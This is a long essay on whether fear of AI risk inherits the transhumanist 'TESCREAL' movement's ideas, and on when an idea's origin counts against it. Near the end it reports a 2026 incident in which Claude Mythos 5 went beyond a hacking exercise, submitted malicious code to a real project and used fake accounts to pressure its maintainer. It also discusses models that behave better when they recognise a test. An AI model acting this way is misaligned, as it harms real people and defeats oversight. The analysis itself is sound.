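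Moynihan worked with Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and says he wants to show real progress in the history of ideas and to counter historians who use the past to discredit what we now believe. So he too had a reason to give the subject a distinguished past. But his main examples are in published books that anyone can check, and one of them fills a gap in the history of the stakes claim. In 1874 the philosopher Henry Sidgwick concluded that, for a utilitarian, no crime could be worse than letting humanity die out. Parfit cited Sidgwick on this point in 1984, and Bostrom's history names Parfit's book. Sidgwick's and Parfit's arguments about extinction belong to moral philosophy and have nothing to do with machines.

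The literary, scientific and futurist lines overlap on the speed claim, which the futurists inherited. Good recommended science fiction, Vinge wrote it and quoted Good, and Yudkowsky found his life's work in a book of Vinge's stories. The futurists probably worked out much of the control problem again for themselves, because none of them seems to have read the best earlier discussions of it, by Wiener in 1960 and Good in 1970.

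## Is today's concern the transhumanist movement under another name?

In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in the online journal *First Monday* in 2024, Gebru and Torres argue that the transhumanist movement itself, and not just some of its ideas, has continued with many of the same people and far more money. They argue that it now drives both the race to build powerful AI and the fear of what that AI will do. They wanted to know why so many organisations are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could handle almost any intellectual task, when engineers normally build things for a particular use and test whether they work. According to Jaiswal (2025), in a summary also called *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they read the writings of leading figures, followed journalists' reports on funding, and used other scholars' histories of eugenics.

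### Seven movements, one family

Torres had already gone through the seven movements one by one in a June 2023 Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, and compared them to suburban towns that sprawl into one another until nobody can find the borders. Most of the dates in the table come from Globaia's digest of the 2024 paper.

| Movement | Began | Main idea | Link to the others |
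|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | 1957 as a word, late 1980s as a movement | Use technology to become more than human | Parent of the rest |
| Extropianism | 1988 | Unlimited growth in life and intelligence, without government direction | Bostrom and Yudkowsky took part |
| Singularitarianism | 1991 as a word | Self-improving AI will soon transform everything | Yudkowsky and Kurzweil, its best-known figures, both knew the Extropians |
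| Cosmism | 2010 in its modern form | Our successors should spread through the universe and remake it | Goertzel, a former Extropian, wrote its manifesto |
| Rationalism | 2009 | Train people to reason better | Yudkowsky founded its main website, LessWrong |
| Effective altruism | 2011 | Use evidence to do the most good | Shared members with rationalism, and offices with Bostrom's institute |
| Longtermism | Late 2010s | Give great weight to the far future | Bostrom and effective altruists at Oxford developed it |

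The same people appear in several of the movements. Torres connects Bostrom with six of the seven, all except cosmism. The movements also share a view of the future in which technology leads to either paradise or extinction. Torres uses this shared view to explain how Yudkowsky, who wants AI research stopped, can be grouped with the investor Marc Andreessen, who calls developing AI a moral obligation. Both expect AI to determine humanity's future, but they disagree about how likely each outcome is.

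Most of the links are easy to document, but the one between rationalism and effective altruism is weaker. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, a later defence of the label, Torres writes that effective altruism emerged out of rationalism. But two former hedge fund analysts founded GiveWell in 2007 to find charities that save lives cheaply, and the philosopher Toby Ord started Giving What We Can at Oxford in 2009 to raise money against global poverty. Neither group began with AI. Karnofsky, one of the two analysts, wrote the long criticism of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012. The rationalists and the charity evaluators seem to have started separately and come together later.

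### The charge of eugenics

Gebru and Torres trace the family back further than the 1990s, to the attempt to improve humanity by breeding. Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin, wanted people with desirable traits to have more children and people without them to have fewer. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Gebru and Torres describe today's transhumanists as a second wave, who want to improve people within a single generation through genetic engineering and other technology. Torres's encyclopedia entry, *TESCREAL*, adds nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism to the roots. So even the critics' history starts long before the Extropians. It also starts at the same point as the literary history, since in the 1860s Galton and Samuel Butler were both working out what Darwin's theory meant for humanity.

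Gebru and Torres's more recent evidence is about attitudes to intelligence. In 1996 some members of the Extropians' list ranked races by intelligence, and others worried that journalists would call transhumanists neo-Nazis. Bostrom wrote one of the racist messages. He apologised for it and repudiated it in 2023, after Torres found it, though Torres objects that he never withdrew the claim about race and intelligence. Gebru and Torres also point out that his 2002 paper on existential risks includes the possibility that less intelligent people will outbreed the rest, but Bostrom added there that human evolution is too slow for this to matter before other developments overtake it. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that the Centre for Effective Altruism had tested a scheme for scoring people in which someone with an IQ of 100 lost points and people working on AI scored higher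 than people working on poverty.

This is good evidence that some leading members held ugly views, and that an interest in IQ was common to several of the movements. It is weaker evidence that the movements descend from eugenics. The Extropians shared the word "transhumanism" with Huxley, but they wanted individuals to choose their own improvements, whereas the eugenicists of the early twentieth century persuaded governments to sterilise people by force. Torres replies that "liberal eugenics", in which parents and individuals do the choosing, is still eugenics.

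*Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) extends the charge, arguing that the old eugenicists wanted some groups of humans to dominate others, while today's want a new species to take over from all of us. When a newspaper columnist asked the investor Peter Thiel whether the human race should survive, Thiel hesitated for some time before saying yes. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, says he meets many AI researchers who think it would be good to wipe people out. A symposium held in a San Francisco mansion in 2025 was titled "Worthy Successor". These examples show that some influential people hold such views, but not how many. They also fit awkwardly into the case against AI safety, because the people at the symposium were looking forward to the outcome that AI safety advocates fear.

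### What "aligned" AI would deliver

Torres deals with this difficulty in *AI Safety, Explained*, published two weeks after Coxon's resignation. Torres starts from Bostrom's definition of existential risk, under which permanently missing the posthuman future is itself an existential catastrophe. Safety researchers call an AI "aligned" if it does not cause such a catastrophe. Torres concludes that, in the traditional sense, an aligned AI is one that brings about the posthuman utopia. By this standard, safety research will have succeeded even if posthumans then replace us and our species dies out.

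In October, Torres (2026) added in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that most people in the movement want to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds, rather than hand the world to machines unrelated to us. Bostrom's definition allows for this, which people who hear the word "extinction" on the news would probably not expect.

The argument fits the early texts well. Yudkowsky's imaginary "Sysop" of 2000, for example, had orders to let everyone upload their minds. But preventing a catastrophe only keeps a good future possible. It doesn't bring that future about, even if the people doing the work hope for it. An AI that wrote good software, answered questions and left every large decision to voters would cause no existential catastrophe, but it wouldn't create a utopia either.

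People who do not have the utopia in mind now use the word "alignment" too. An engineer who stops a coding assistant from deleting files and then lying about it would call that alignment, and may have no opinion about mind uploading. Torres allows for this with the word "traditional." The founders' hopes still matter because somebody has to decide what a superintelligence is aligned with. *The Media Is Failing Us* (Torres, 2026) gives the example of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written that superintelligence could let people upload their minds within years rather than centuries.

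### From the mailing list to the laboratories

DeepMind has the most direct connection to the movement. Shane Legg once worked for Ben Goertzel and gave him the term "artificial general intelligence", which Goertzel popularized. In 2006 Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Thiel started the Singularity Summit, an annual conference. Legg and Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010, met Thiel through the summit and won his backing. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had become convinced of the danger by reading Yudkowsky, also invested early. In 2011, when Legg was already trying to build AI, he told an interviewer on LessWrong that it was his "number 1 risk for this century".

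Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped lead to the founding of OpenAI. Elon Musk recommended the book in August 2014, and Sam Altman praised it on his blog six months later. The Liberati's *Tech and the future part two* (2026), which draws on Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, says that Bostrom deeply influenced both men and that they thought DeepMind too irresponsible to be allowed to win the AI race. They and others founded OpenAI in December 2015. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai". He was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who by then wanted such companies closed, but it is hard to see why he would have made up the influence.

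Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Torres calls Amodei an early effective altruist and says that Kurzweil and Yudkowsky inspired him to work on AI. Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who later went to prison for fraud, led the second, which raised $580 million in 2022.

Research institutes were founded alongside the companies. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Tallinn helped to found a centre at Cambridge in 2012 and the Future of Life Institute in 2014. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute wrote the open letter that asked laboratories to pause for six months. The largest charitable funder was Open Philanthropy, which spent the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Karnofsky, who ran it, had read the futurists'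 case and publicly rejected it, but by 2016 he had changed his mind about the danger from AI. The following year Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million.

Jaiswal reports Gebru and Torres's estimate that eight current and former billionaires put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. The total must include ordinary investment in technology companies, since charitable spending on AI risk came to far less. It also includes money from Andreessen, who thinks the risk is slight.

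These links show that the futurists helped bring about today's industry and its safety teams. But Torres overstated their role in November 2026 by writing that every major company in the race "directly emerged" from the movement, for ideological reasons and not for profit. Google started its own deep learning group in 2011, before it bought DeepMind. Meta's laboratory opened in 2013 under Yann LeCun, who dismisses existential risk from AI, and the Chinese company DeepSeek came out of a hedge fund. Torres says that profit became important only after the release of ChatGPT in 2022, but OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 because it could not raise enough in donations, and Microsoft invested a billion dollars in it that summer. Torres had been more careful in 2023, granting that Microsoft and Google were after profit and calling ideology the other part of the picture.

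The technology itself came from outside the transhumanist movement. Geoffrey Hinton and two students showed in 2012 how well large neural networks could recognise images, and in 2017 a team at Google designed the transformer, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, to improve translation. Without the Extropians, large language models would probably still exist, though they might have arrived a few years later. The companies building them would have been much less likely to employ people to work on the risk of extinction.

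### How the community keeps its beliefs going

The same issue of *First Monday* carried a different kind of study, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues. To learn how people in AI safety come to agree on what is true, they analysed career advice and web forums, forecasts of AI progress, technical safety research, and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping communities had merged into one, and that the ways it recruits members and produces knowledge support each other.

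For example, a student might read that AI safety is the most valuable career open to her, join a forum to learn more, find the forecasts there, and enter a competition whose judges come from the same forum. If she does well, a donor who trusts those judges might pay for her first year of research, and her results might then appear in the next forecasts and career guides. People check her work at each stage, but nearly all of them already think the problem is urgent.

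Ahmed and her colleagues studied what the community publishes and organises, so their work shows how the community could sustain its beliefs, but not that those beliefs are wrong. Other fields recruit in similar ways; few people who think climate change is trivial take doctorates in climate science. But climate scientists can compare their models with each year's temperatures, while nobody has yet observed a superintelligence, so agreement among AI safety researchers is weaker evidence than agreement in a field with more data. Even the 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, which people often cite as outside confirmation, came from AI Impacts, an organisation within the community, although most respondents were not members.

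Ahmed and her colleagues name effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk as the field's foundations, and put much less emphasis on transhumanism. Someone who joined the field in 2020 could therefore spend years in it and rarely encounter the transhumanist hopes that filled the Extropians' mailing list.

### Three scientists from outside

Three famous AI researchers from outside the transhumanist movement, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, now share the concern. Bengio and Hinton won the Turing Award, computing's highest award, with LeCun for their work on neural networks, and Russell co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. If the concern were just the old movement, outsiders would seldom share it unless they had joined. In May 2023 Gebru wrote that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself with the #TESCREAL bundle", as People of Color in Tech (2023)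 reports. Her evidence was that he had written about "rogue AI" and cited Bostrom.

Russell came to the question independently. The first edition of his textbook, in 1995, ended with the question of what would happen if the field succeeded. His research also led towards the goal claim. From 1998 he worked on machines that infer what people want from their behaviour, a problem that arises only if people cannot simply write their goals down. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposed building machines that remain uncertain about our preferences and therefore have a reason to let us switch them off. He gave Wiener much of the credit for the basic worry.

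But Russell had also read the futurists. The 2009 edition of the textbook mentions Omohundro's chess program and Yudkowsky's plans for Friendly AI, five years before Russell began to warn the public. When he opened a research centre at Berkeley in 2016, Open Philanthropy gave it more than $5 million. Russell had come up with his question and part of the answer himself, and he found that people from the movement had been working on the rest of the answer.

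Hinton accepted much of the argument years before it greatly worried him. In 2015 he told a *New Yorker* reporter that he was in the "hopeless" camp about controlling human-level AI, but that he did not expect it before 2070. Bostrom, who was there, asked why he carried on with the research, and Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

Hinton had been trying to design computers that saved electricity by working more like brains. In early 2023 he came to think that digital computers had an advantage he had underrated. Identical copies of a digital network can each train on different data and then share everything they have learnt by averaging the changes to their connections, whereas people have to explain things to each other in sentences. He also noticed that the best language models held far more knowledge than any person, with about a hundredth as many connections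 as a brain. He left Google that May to speak freely. Bostrom's book had listed easy copying and shared memory among the advantages of digital minds, but Hinton arrived at them from his own work on hardware.

Bengio said that ChatGPT had changed his mind. He had expected human-level AI to take decades or longer, and now put it five to twenty years away with 90 per cent confidence. He has also said that thinking about his children and grandchild made it hard to stay emotionally detached from the danger. His essay of May 2023 describes ways an AI might turn against us, including people deliberately giving it bad goals and the AI adopting self-preservation as a means to some other end. The second is the power claim, which Bengio got from the literature that Omohundro and Bostrom started, so Gebru was right about the citation.

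So the three were most independent about capability, the claim they were best qualified to judge. Russell had also done relevant work of his own on goals, but Omohundro made the claim about power before any of them. Hinton and Bengio could still judge for themselves an argument they first heard from others, because they had spent their careers studying AI. However, we can't count the three as having each discovered the whole argument independently.

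None of them rested the case on a posthuman future. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) review 81 academic papers on the risk. They write that influential proponents such as Musk, Thiel, Andreessen, Altman and Bostrom come from the longtermist movement, and they list Hinton and Bengio separately, as established scientists who signed the public warnings. They found many bold and unsupported claims in the papers, and they complain that scholars have sorted the proponents by ideology while paying little attention to whether the futures those proponents describe are plausible.

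### Is there one movement?

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay for a magazine with close ties to effective altruism, Ozy Brennan accepts part of the case and draws a comparison with American politics. A medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both want elections, free speech and equal laws, and would need a term such as "liberal democracy" to make sense of their quarrels. Brennan argues that Andreessen and Yudkowsky likewise agree that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that our descendants should spread to the stars.

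But Brennan thinks that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Some work on preventing pandemics and give a fifth of their salaries to buy malaria nets.

James Hughes, a sociologist who once ran the World Transhumanist Association, and the computer scientist Eli Sennesh were harsher. In *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), they compared the idea to a conspiracy theory that joins philosophies with incompatible principles into a single plot. They also defended a left-wing tradition of futurism that includes the communist J. D. Bernal. Its followers want ordinary people to control new technology and share its benefits. They may hope for much longer lives but detest nearly everything the Extropians wrote about government.

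Torres answers some of these objections in a defence of the acronym. Torres places a *libertarian* transhumanism at the core of the bundle, which allows for transhumanists like Hughes who are not libertarians, and acknowledges that members of the bundle disagree. Torres imagines a Silicon Valley party where one guest wants AI to replace us, another wants to upload his mind and a third wants research halted until AI is safe. All three expect a superintelligence to fill the universe with conscious beings. Torres calls their disagreements "relatively small variations" on one vision, and challenges sceptics to explain the AI race without mentioning all seven movements.

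These are small variations to a historian of ideas, but the difference between "now" and "halt" matters to anyone deciding whether a laboratory should train its next model. The label explains why people in the bundle find AI so important, but you can't predict from it which of the two they will choose.

The answer depends largely on who counts as a member, which Torres has defined in different ways. In a 2023 article, Torres first defined a "TESCREAList" as someone who endorses most or all of the movements, and later as anyone "linked to more than one". *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* sets a stricter test, under which a person must believe that we ought to create posthumans, though Torres notes there that Gebru may disagree. The stricter test resolves Brennan's objection, since an effective altruist who merely fears AI no longer counts. But it also means that Bengio no longer counts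 just for citing Bostrom. Nearly all the people worried about AI belong to the movement under the loose definition, but many of them do not share its central belief, which the strict definition requires.

Both sides have something at stake. Torres belonged to the movement from 2009 to 2019 and is founding an institute to oppose it, as announced in November in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026). Some of the movement's defenders have applied the critics' method to the critics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces the critics' talk of end-times religion to theological debates of the early and middle twentieth century.

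### What would be left without the posthuman ideal

Suppose someone rejects the transhumanist ideal completely because she thinks that people should stay human, that uploading is a form of suicide and that the galaxies can be left alone. That alone gives her no reason to change her mind about the capability claim, because what machines will be able to do does not depend on what she would like to become. The speed claim depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier. The power claim depends on how machines that plan will behave, and a machine with a use for electricity would have that use whatever ideals people held.

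The ideal relies on the factual assumption that a machine could do everything human thought does, and this assumption also supports the capability claim. Someone who rejects the assumption might reject both. But someone can also believe that an upload would not be them, or would feel nothing, and still expect a machine to plan better than they do.

Someone who would count even a perfectly executed transhumanist utopia as a failure would endorse fewer futures than Bostrom, which makes the goal claim harder for her to reject. Torres takes this view, and therefore expects human extinction from an aligned superintelligence as well as from a misaligned one. The outcome claim still holds too, although a permanent halt to technology would no longer count as one of the disasters.

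Without transhumanist assumptions, only the claim about the stakes becomes much weaker. Bostrom's 10⁵⁸ possible lives no longer count, because they are digital. But suppose eight billion people, each living for eighty years, stay on Earth for the billion years or so that it may remain habitable. That makes 10¹⁷ lives, or 12.5 million for every person alive now. Anyone who counts future people equally will still think their loss far worse than eight billion deaths. Sidgwick reached a similar conclusion in 1874. Brennan points out that someone who expects AI to cause extinction within thirty years has enough reason to worry without considering the distant future.

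The argument for building a superintelligence depends far more on the posthuman ideal than the argument about its risks does. The Extropians wanted a superintelligence soon largely because of what it could give them. Without those rewards, waiting means giving up much less, and never building one becomes a reasonable choice. Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

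## Does an argument's origin count against it?

Someone could accept every link that Gebru and Torres draw between the Extropians and today's laboratories and still not know whether to worry about AI. Logic textbooks mostly teach that who first believed a claim, and what they hoped to gain from it, is irrelevant to whether the claim is true. Some philosophers think this is too strict, but the exceptions they allow help critics of the AI argument less than one might expect.

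### Finding an idea and defending it

The chemist August Kekulé said that he worked out the structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake with its tail in its mouth. A dream is a poor reason to believe that benzene's six carbon atoms form a ring, but chemists believe it because they have tested it. They found, as they would expect from a ring, that replacing any one hydrogen atom with chlorine gives the same compound, and that replacing two can give exactly three compounds.

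In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery, which is how someone came to an idea, from the context of justification, which is the case for accepting it. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, reports widespread agreement since then that the distinction matters. People who confuse the two commit the genetic fallacy, which is treating a belief's origin as settling whether it is true. LibreTexts' textbook entry *Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of a listener who decides that a senator's reasons must be bad because she got the idea from a dream.

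*When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (Klement 2002) reports that textbooks disagree about whether the genetic fallacy covers only attempts to discredit a belief or also attempts to support one. The wider definition is fairer here, because both sides appeal to origins. If it is a mistake to reject the speed claim because libertarians who wanted to live forever discussed it, it is also a mistake to accept it because a wartime codebreaker stated it first.

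Klement imagines a politician who supports a gun control policy only because she learned from a study that she would otherwise lose the election. Her motive does not make the policy wrong. If she had lost donations by supporting it, we might admire her courage, but that would not make the policy right. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested, which is good evidence that he meant what he said but much weaker evidence that he was right.

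### When the cause of a belief matters

Klement thinks the textbooks oversimplify. Suppose he believes the cat is on the mat because he is looking at it from a few feet away in daylight. The way he formed this belief is an excellent reason to think it true, because people are rarely wrong about things they see that clearly.

It is harder to show that a belief is false because it has a bad origin. A person who answers yes-or-no questions by shaking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, will still be right about half the time. To show from its origin that a belief is probably false, a critic has to show that it came from a method that does worse than chance. Such methods are rare, though Klement gives the example of teenagers determined to disagree with everything their parents believe.

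Most critics who bring up origins need only a debunking argument, which concludes that a belief is unjustified but leaves open whether it is false. The philosopher Guy Kahane set out the form in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011). One premise identifies what caused the belief. The other is that this cause does not track the truth, so it would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. Similarly, a clock that stopped at ten past four shows that time at any hour. It may really be ten past four, but someone with nothing else to go by can't tell. Someone who has also just heard the time on the radio can ignore the clock.

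Roger White, in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), doubted that these explanations are as damaging as they seem. One of his examples is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who studied at Oxford and came away convinced that some statements are true purely because of what their words mean. Cohen noticed that people who had studied at Harvard mostly thought otherwise, with arguments of their own, and that he would probably have agreed with them if he had gone there. White thought much of the worry in such cases comes from the disagreement itself. Cohen should be troubled that capable people considered the same arguments and rejected them, and he could have learned that without knowing where anyone had studied.

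Someone who fears AI only because a friend once sent her a link to LessWrong is in much the same position as Cohen. People come across good arguments by accident too, so the accident isn't a serious problem. She has more reason to be troubled that Yann LeCun, who knows the field far better than she does, has heard the argument and dismisses it.

### What a group's agreement is worth

Suppose a person gives a claim a 20 per cent chance of being true, then learns that a certain group believes it. According to probability theory, how much the person should change that estimate depends on how likely the group was to believe the claim if it is true, compared with how likely if it is false.

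A group might have a 0.9 probability of believing the claim if it were true and 0.8 if it were false. If 200 of 1,000 such claims are true, the group believes 180 of the true ones and 640 of the 800 false ones. Only 180 of the 820 claims it believes are true, so its agreement should raise the claim's probability only from 20 per cent to about 22 per cent.

A more hesitant group might believe a true claim with probability 0.6 and a false one with probability 0.2. It would then believe 120 of the 200 true claims and 160 of the 800 false ones. Since 120 of the 280 claims it believes are true, its agreement raises the probability that a claim is true from 20 per cent to about 43 per cent. This group misses more truths than the other, but its agreement is stronger evidence because it is three times as likely to believe a true claim as a false one.

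| Chance the group believes it if true | Chance if false | 20 per cent becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 22 per cent |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 43 per cent |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 20 per cent |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 11 per cent |

The third row shows the stopped-clock case. A completely successful debunking argument returns our estimate to 20 per cent, which is what it would have been if we had never heard of the group. The estimate should fall below that, as in the last row, only if the group is more likely to believe the claim when it is false than when it is true.

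Selection can make a belief nearly as common in a group if it is false as if it is true. If only people who fear AI apply for jobs in AI safety, nearly everyone in the field will fear AI, whether or not it is dangerous. Asking them whether AI is dangerous would then be as uninformative as asking the members of a vegetarian society whether people should eat meat.

Agreement between groups counts for more if they reached their views separately. Two independent, hesitant groups would raise a probability of 20 per cent to 69 per cent. If the second group copied the first, the probability would stay at 43 per cent, the same as with one group. Bengio, Hinton and Russell fall in between, because each worked out part of the argument himself and heard the rest from others.

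We need these sums only when we have to take other people's word for something and can't check the reasons ourselves. If a notorious liar says that 391 is not a prime number because it is 17 times 23, we can multiply 17 by 23. But Cohen had checked his arguments too, and his training probably influenced how good they looked to him. A claim's origin should matter more when the claim relies more on judgement, because upbringing can easily affect whether a long philosophical case seems convincing but can hardly affect a multiplication.

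### How much trust each claim needs

The claim about power depends very little on who makes it. Anyone can follow the steps of Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, and the argument would be no weaker if he had hoped to upload his mind. His critics found a real limit to the argument by examining its reasoning.

People can test much of the capability claim. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report the length of the longest software tasks that AI models can complete at least half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and has now reached 27 hours for the best public models. The researchers work for METR, which evaluates AI systems and employs people who worry about losing control of them, but a sceptic could run similar tests on the same models. Predicting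 whether the trend will continue until machines outdo us at nearly everything requires more judgement.

Good's argument for the speed claim depended on an assumption about returns, and people have begun to collect evidence about that assumption. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two questions that people often confuse: whether AI will soon take over AI research, and whether progress would then keep accelerating. He divides the feedback loop into three stages. Better AI does more research work. That work adds to total research effort, unless a shortage of computing power delays experiments. The extra effort then produces better AI.

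Davidson thinks that work by AI has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without being held back by a shortage of computing power. He thinks this rules out the strongest form of an objection some economists make. But he also thinks a shortage could still slow progress later, and he calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". A reader can follow this reasoning and disagree with any step.

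The data are harder to check. Anthropic gave METR extensive unpublished information for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders have to trust both organisations about the evidence, even if they can assess the reasoning.

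The outcome claim relies heavily on judgement. Someone who gives even odds to each of the three steps, capability, goals and power, ends with a 12.5 per cent chance of disaster. A slightly gloomier person who gives each step 70 per cent ends with 34 per cent, and a slightly more cheerful one who gives each 30 per cent ends with less than 3. None of them has made an obvious mistake, and their temperaments or their friends could easily explain the difference. So when Hubinger says more than 10 per cent, it is reasonable to ask whether people in his circle would give figures like that anyway.

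The stakes claim is a judgement of value, so nobody can test it, and it therefore looks like the best target for a debunking argument. If the TESCREAL account is right, people who dreamed of filling the galaxies would have valued a vast future whether or not it was worth valuing. Sidgwick is a problem for this argument, because he had no such dream and yet wrote in 1874 that human extinction would be uniquely bad.

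Kahane also raised two problems with discrediting values by their origins. First, saying that someone would have held a value whether or not it was true assumes that values can be true independently of what anyone thinks, which many people deny. Second, the method is hard to use only against one's opponents. Evolution probably gave us our concern for people close to us, because ancestors who looked after their families left more descendants. If a suspicious history discredits concern for people a million years from now, it may also discredit the conviction that the living come first. Still, few people would have adopted Bostrom's values on his word alone, so learning where he got them removes little of the support for those values.

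### A test that went wrong

The goal claim can be partly tested, and in July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute did so by accident. While measuring how well AI models could hack, the institute asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the internet connected and the usual safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

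UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt did no harm. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute found out on 28 July, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems.

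Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the exercise in simulation to find out why. The model often concluded, for bad reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. If it had really believed this, its behaviour would be less alarming, much as a soldier who fires blanks in an exercise has not tried to kill anyone. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar problems in other companies' models, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5. They warn that models that give invalid reasons for their actions may be harder to monitor.

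This is good evidence for a modest version of the goal claim. The institute wanted to know whether the model could break into a simulated network, and the model pursued that goal in a way nobody would have endorsed. The fake accounts are also a small example of gaining influence as a means to something else. But the incident is much weaker evidence for the power claim, because the model did not try to protect itself or gather resources for general use. The strength of this evidence does not depend on the Extropians.

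The institute's own mistakes contributed. Cyber Daily reports that the institute had set up the tasks wrongly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more extreme methods. The institute also hadn't told the models not to deceive people, because it hadn't realised that models with alignment training would need that instruction. A badly specified task is still a fair test of the goal claim, which is about what capable machines do when people fail to specify exactly what they want.

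The study does not establish whether Mythos 5 believed its targets were simulated or only wrote that it did. Newer Claude models attacked less often but wrote more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being tested.

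That disagreement matters because a model that can recognise a test might behave well during the test whether or not the model is safe. For example, a safe model might have a 90 per cent chance of passing and an unsafe one an 80 per cent chance. If we gave a model a 20 per cent chance of being safe before the test, a pass should then raise that only to about 22 per cent. A debunking argument can therefore apply to a machine's good behaviour as well as to a person's belief.

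### Checking a company's own assessment

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. It gives four reasons: the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, their known faults would do little harm, severe and pervasive hidden faults are very unlikely, and safeguards would probably limit the damage. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had nevertheless raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

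Anthropic benefits if people accept this conclusion, so it helps that outsiders examined it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did so for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review therefore leaves open whether the models had hidden faults, and its main reason for considering the risk low will no longer hold as models become more capable.

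The reviewers could not remove the need for trust either. They had only Anthropic's internal version of its report, and the company could have vetoed their review or cut parts of it. It did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. A veto makes a favourable review less informative, since the public might never see an unfavourable one, but a company that wanted to hide criticism would probably have blocked this review too. The reviewers also think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples in the internal version that other people cannot examine.

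In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that evaluators should reduce this dependence on trust by publishing as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists would then have to trust only that the evaluators were not lying, and could make the difficult scientific judgements themselves. She calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. It is therefore sensible for now to ask who is making the judgements, though this should matter less as evaluators publish more of their evidence.

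### Ball on provenance and Pinker on the forecast

Philip Ball's October essay is largely about whom to trust. On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", and the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks people react this way because they assume the people who make the technology know best. He cites the linguist Emily Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", and says the real objection to the warnings is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing".

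Ball is entitled to raise this, since the claim that AI is probably dangerous because its builders fear it is already an argument from origin. Klement points out that people can answer such an argument by offering a better explanation of the belief. For example, a mathematician may trust her new proof because her earlier ones held up, but she should trust it less if she was under pressure to publish. Ball can likewise reply that researchers in AI companies work among people who think their product is uniquely powerful. Knowing how to train a language model also doesn't make someone an expert on what societies will do with it. Someone who raised their estimate from 20 to 43 per cent because the builders agreed may have to take back most of that increase.

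But Ball's title, *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, is a prediction that goes further than his argument. The origin of the warnings supports it only if people in AI companies are more likely to predict disaster when none is coming than when one is. Ball suggests that the industry has exploited the story for its own purposes. But commercial interest explains the belief poorly, since Marc Andreessen also invests in AI and thinks the risk is slight. It also does not explain why Turing, in 1951, expected machines to take control, or why Wiener warned about their purposes in 1960. This early history rules out the idea that today's companies invented the fear, though it does not show that Turing and Wiener were right.

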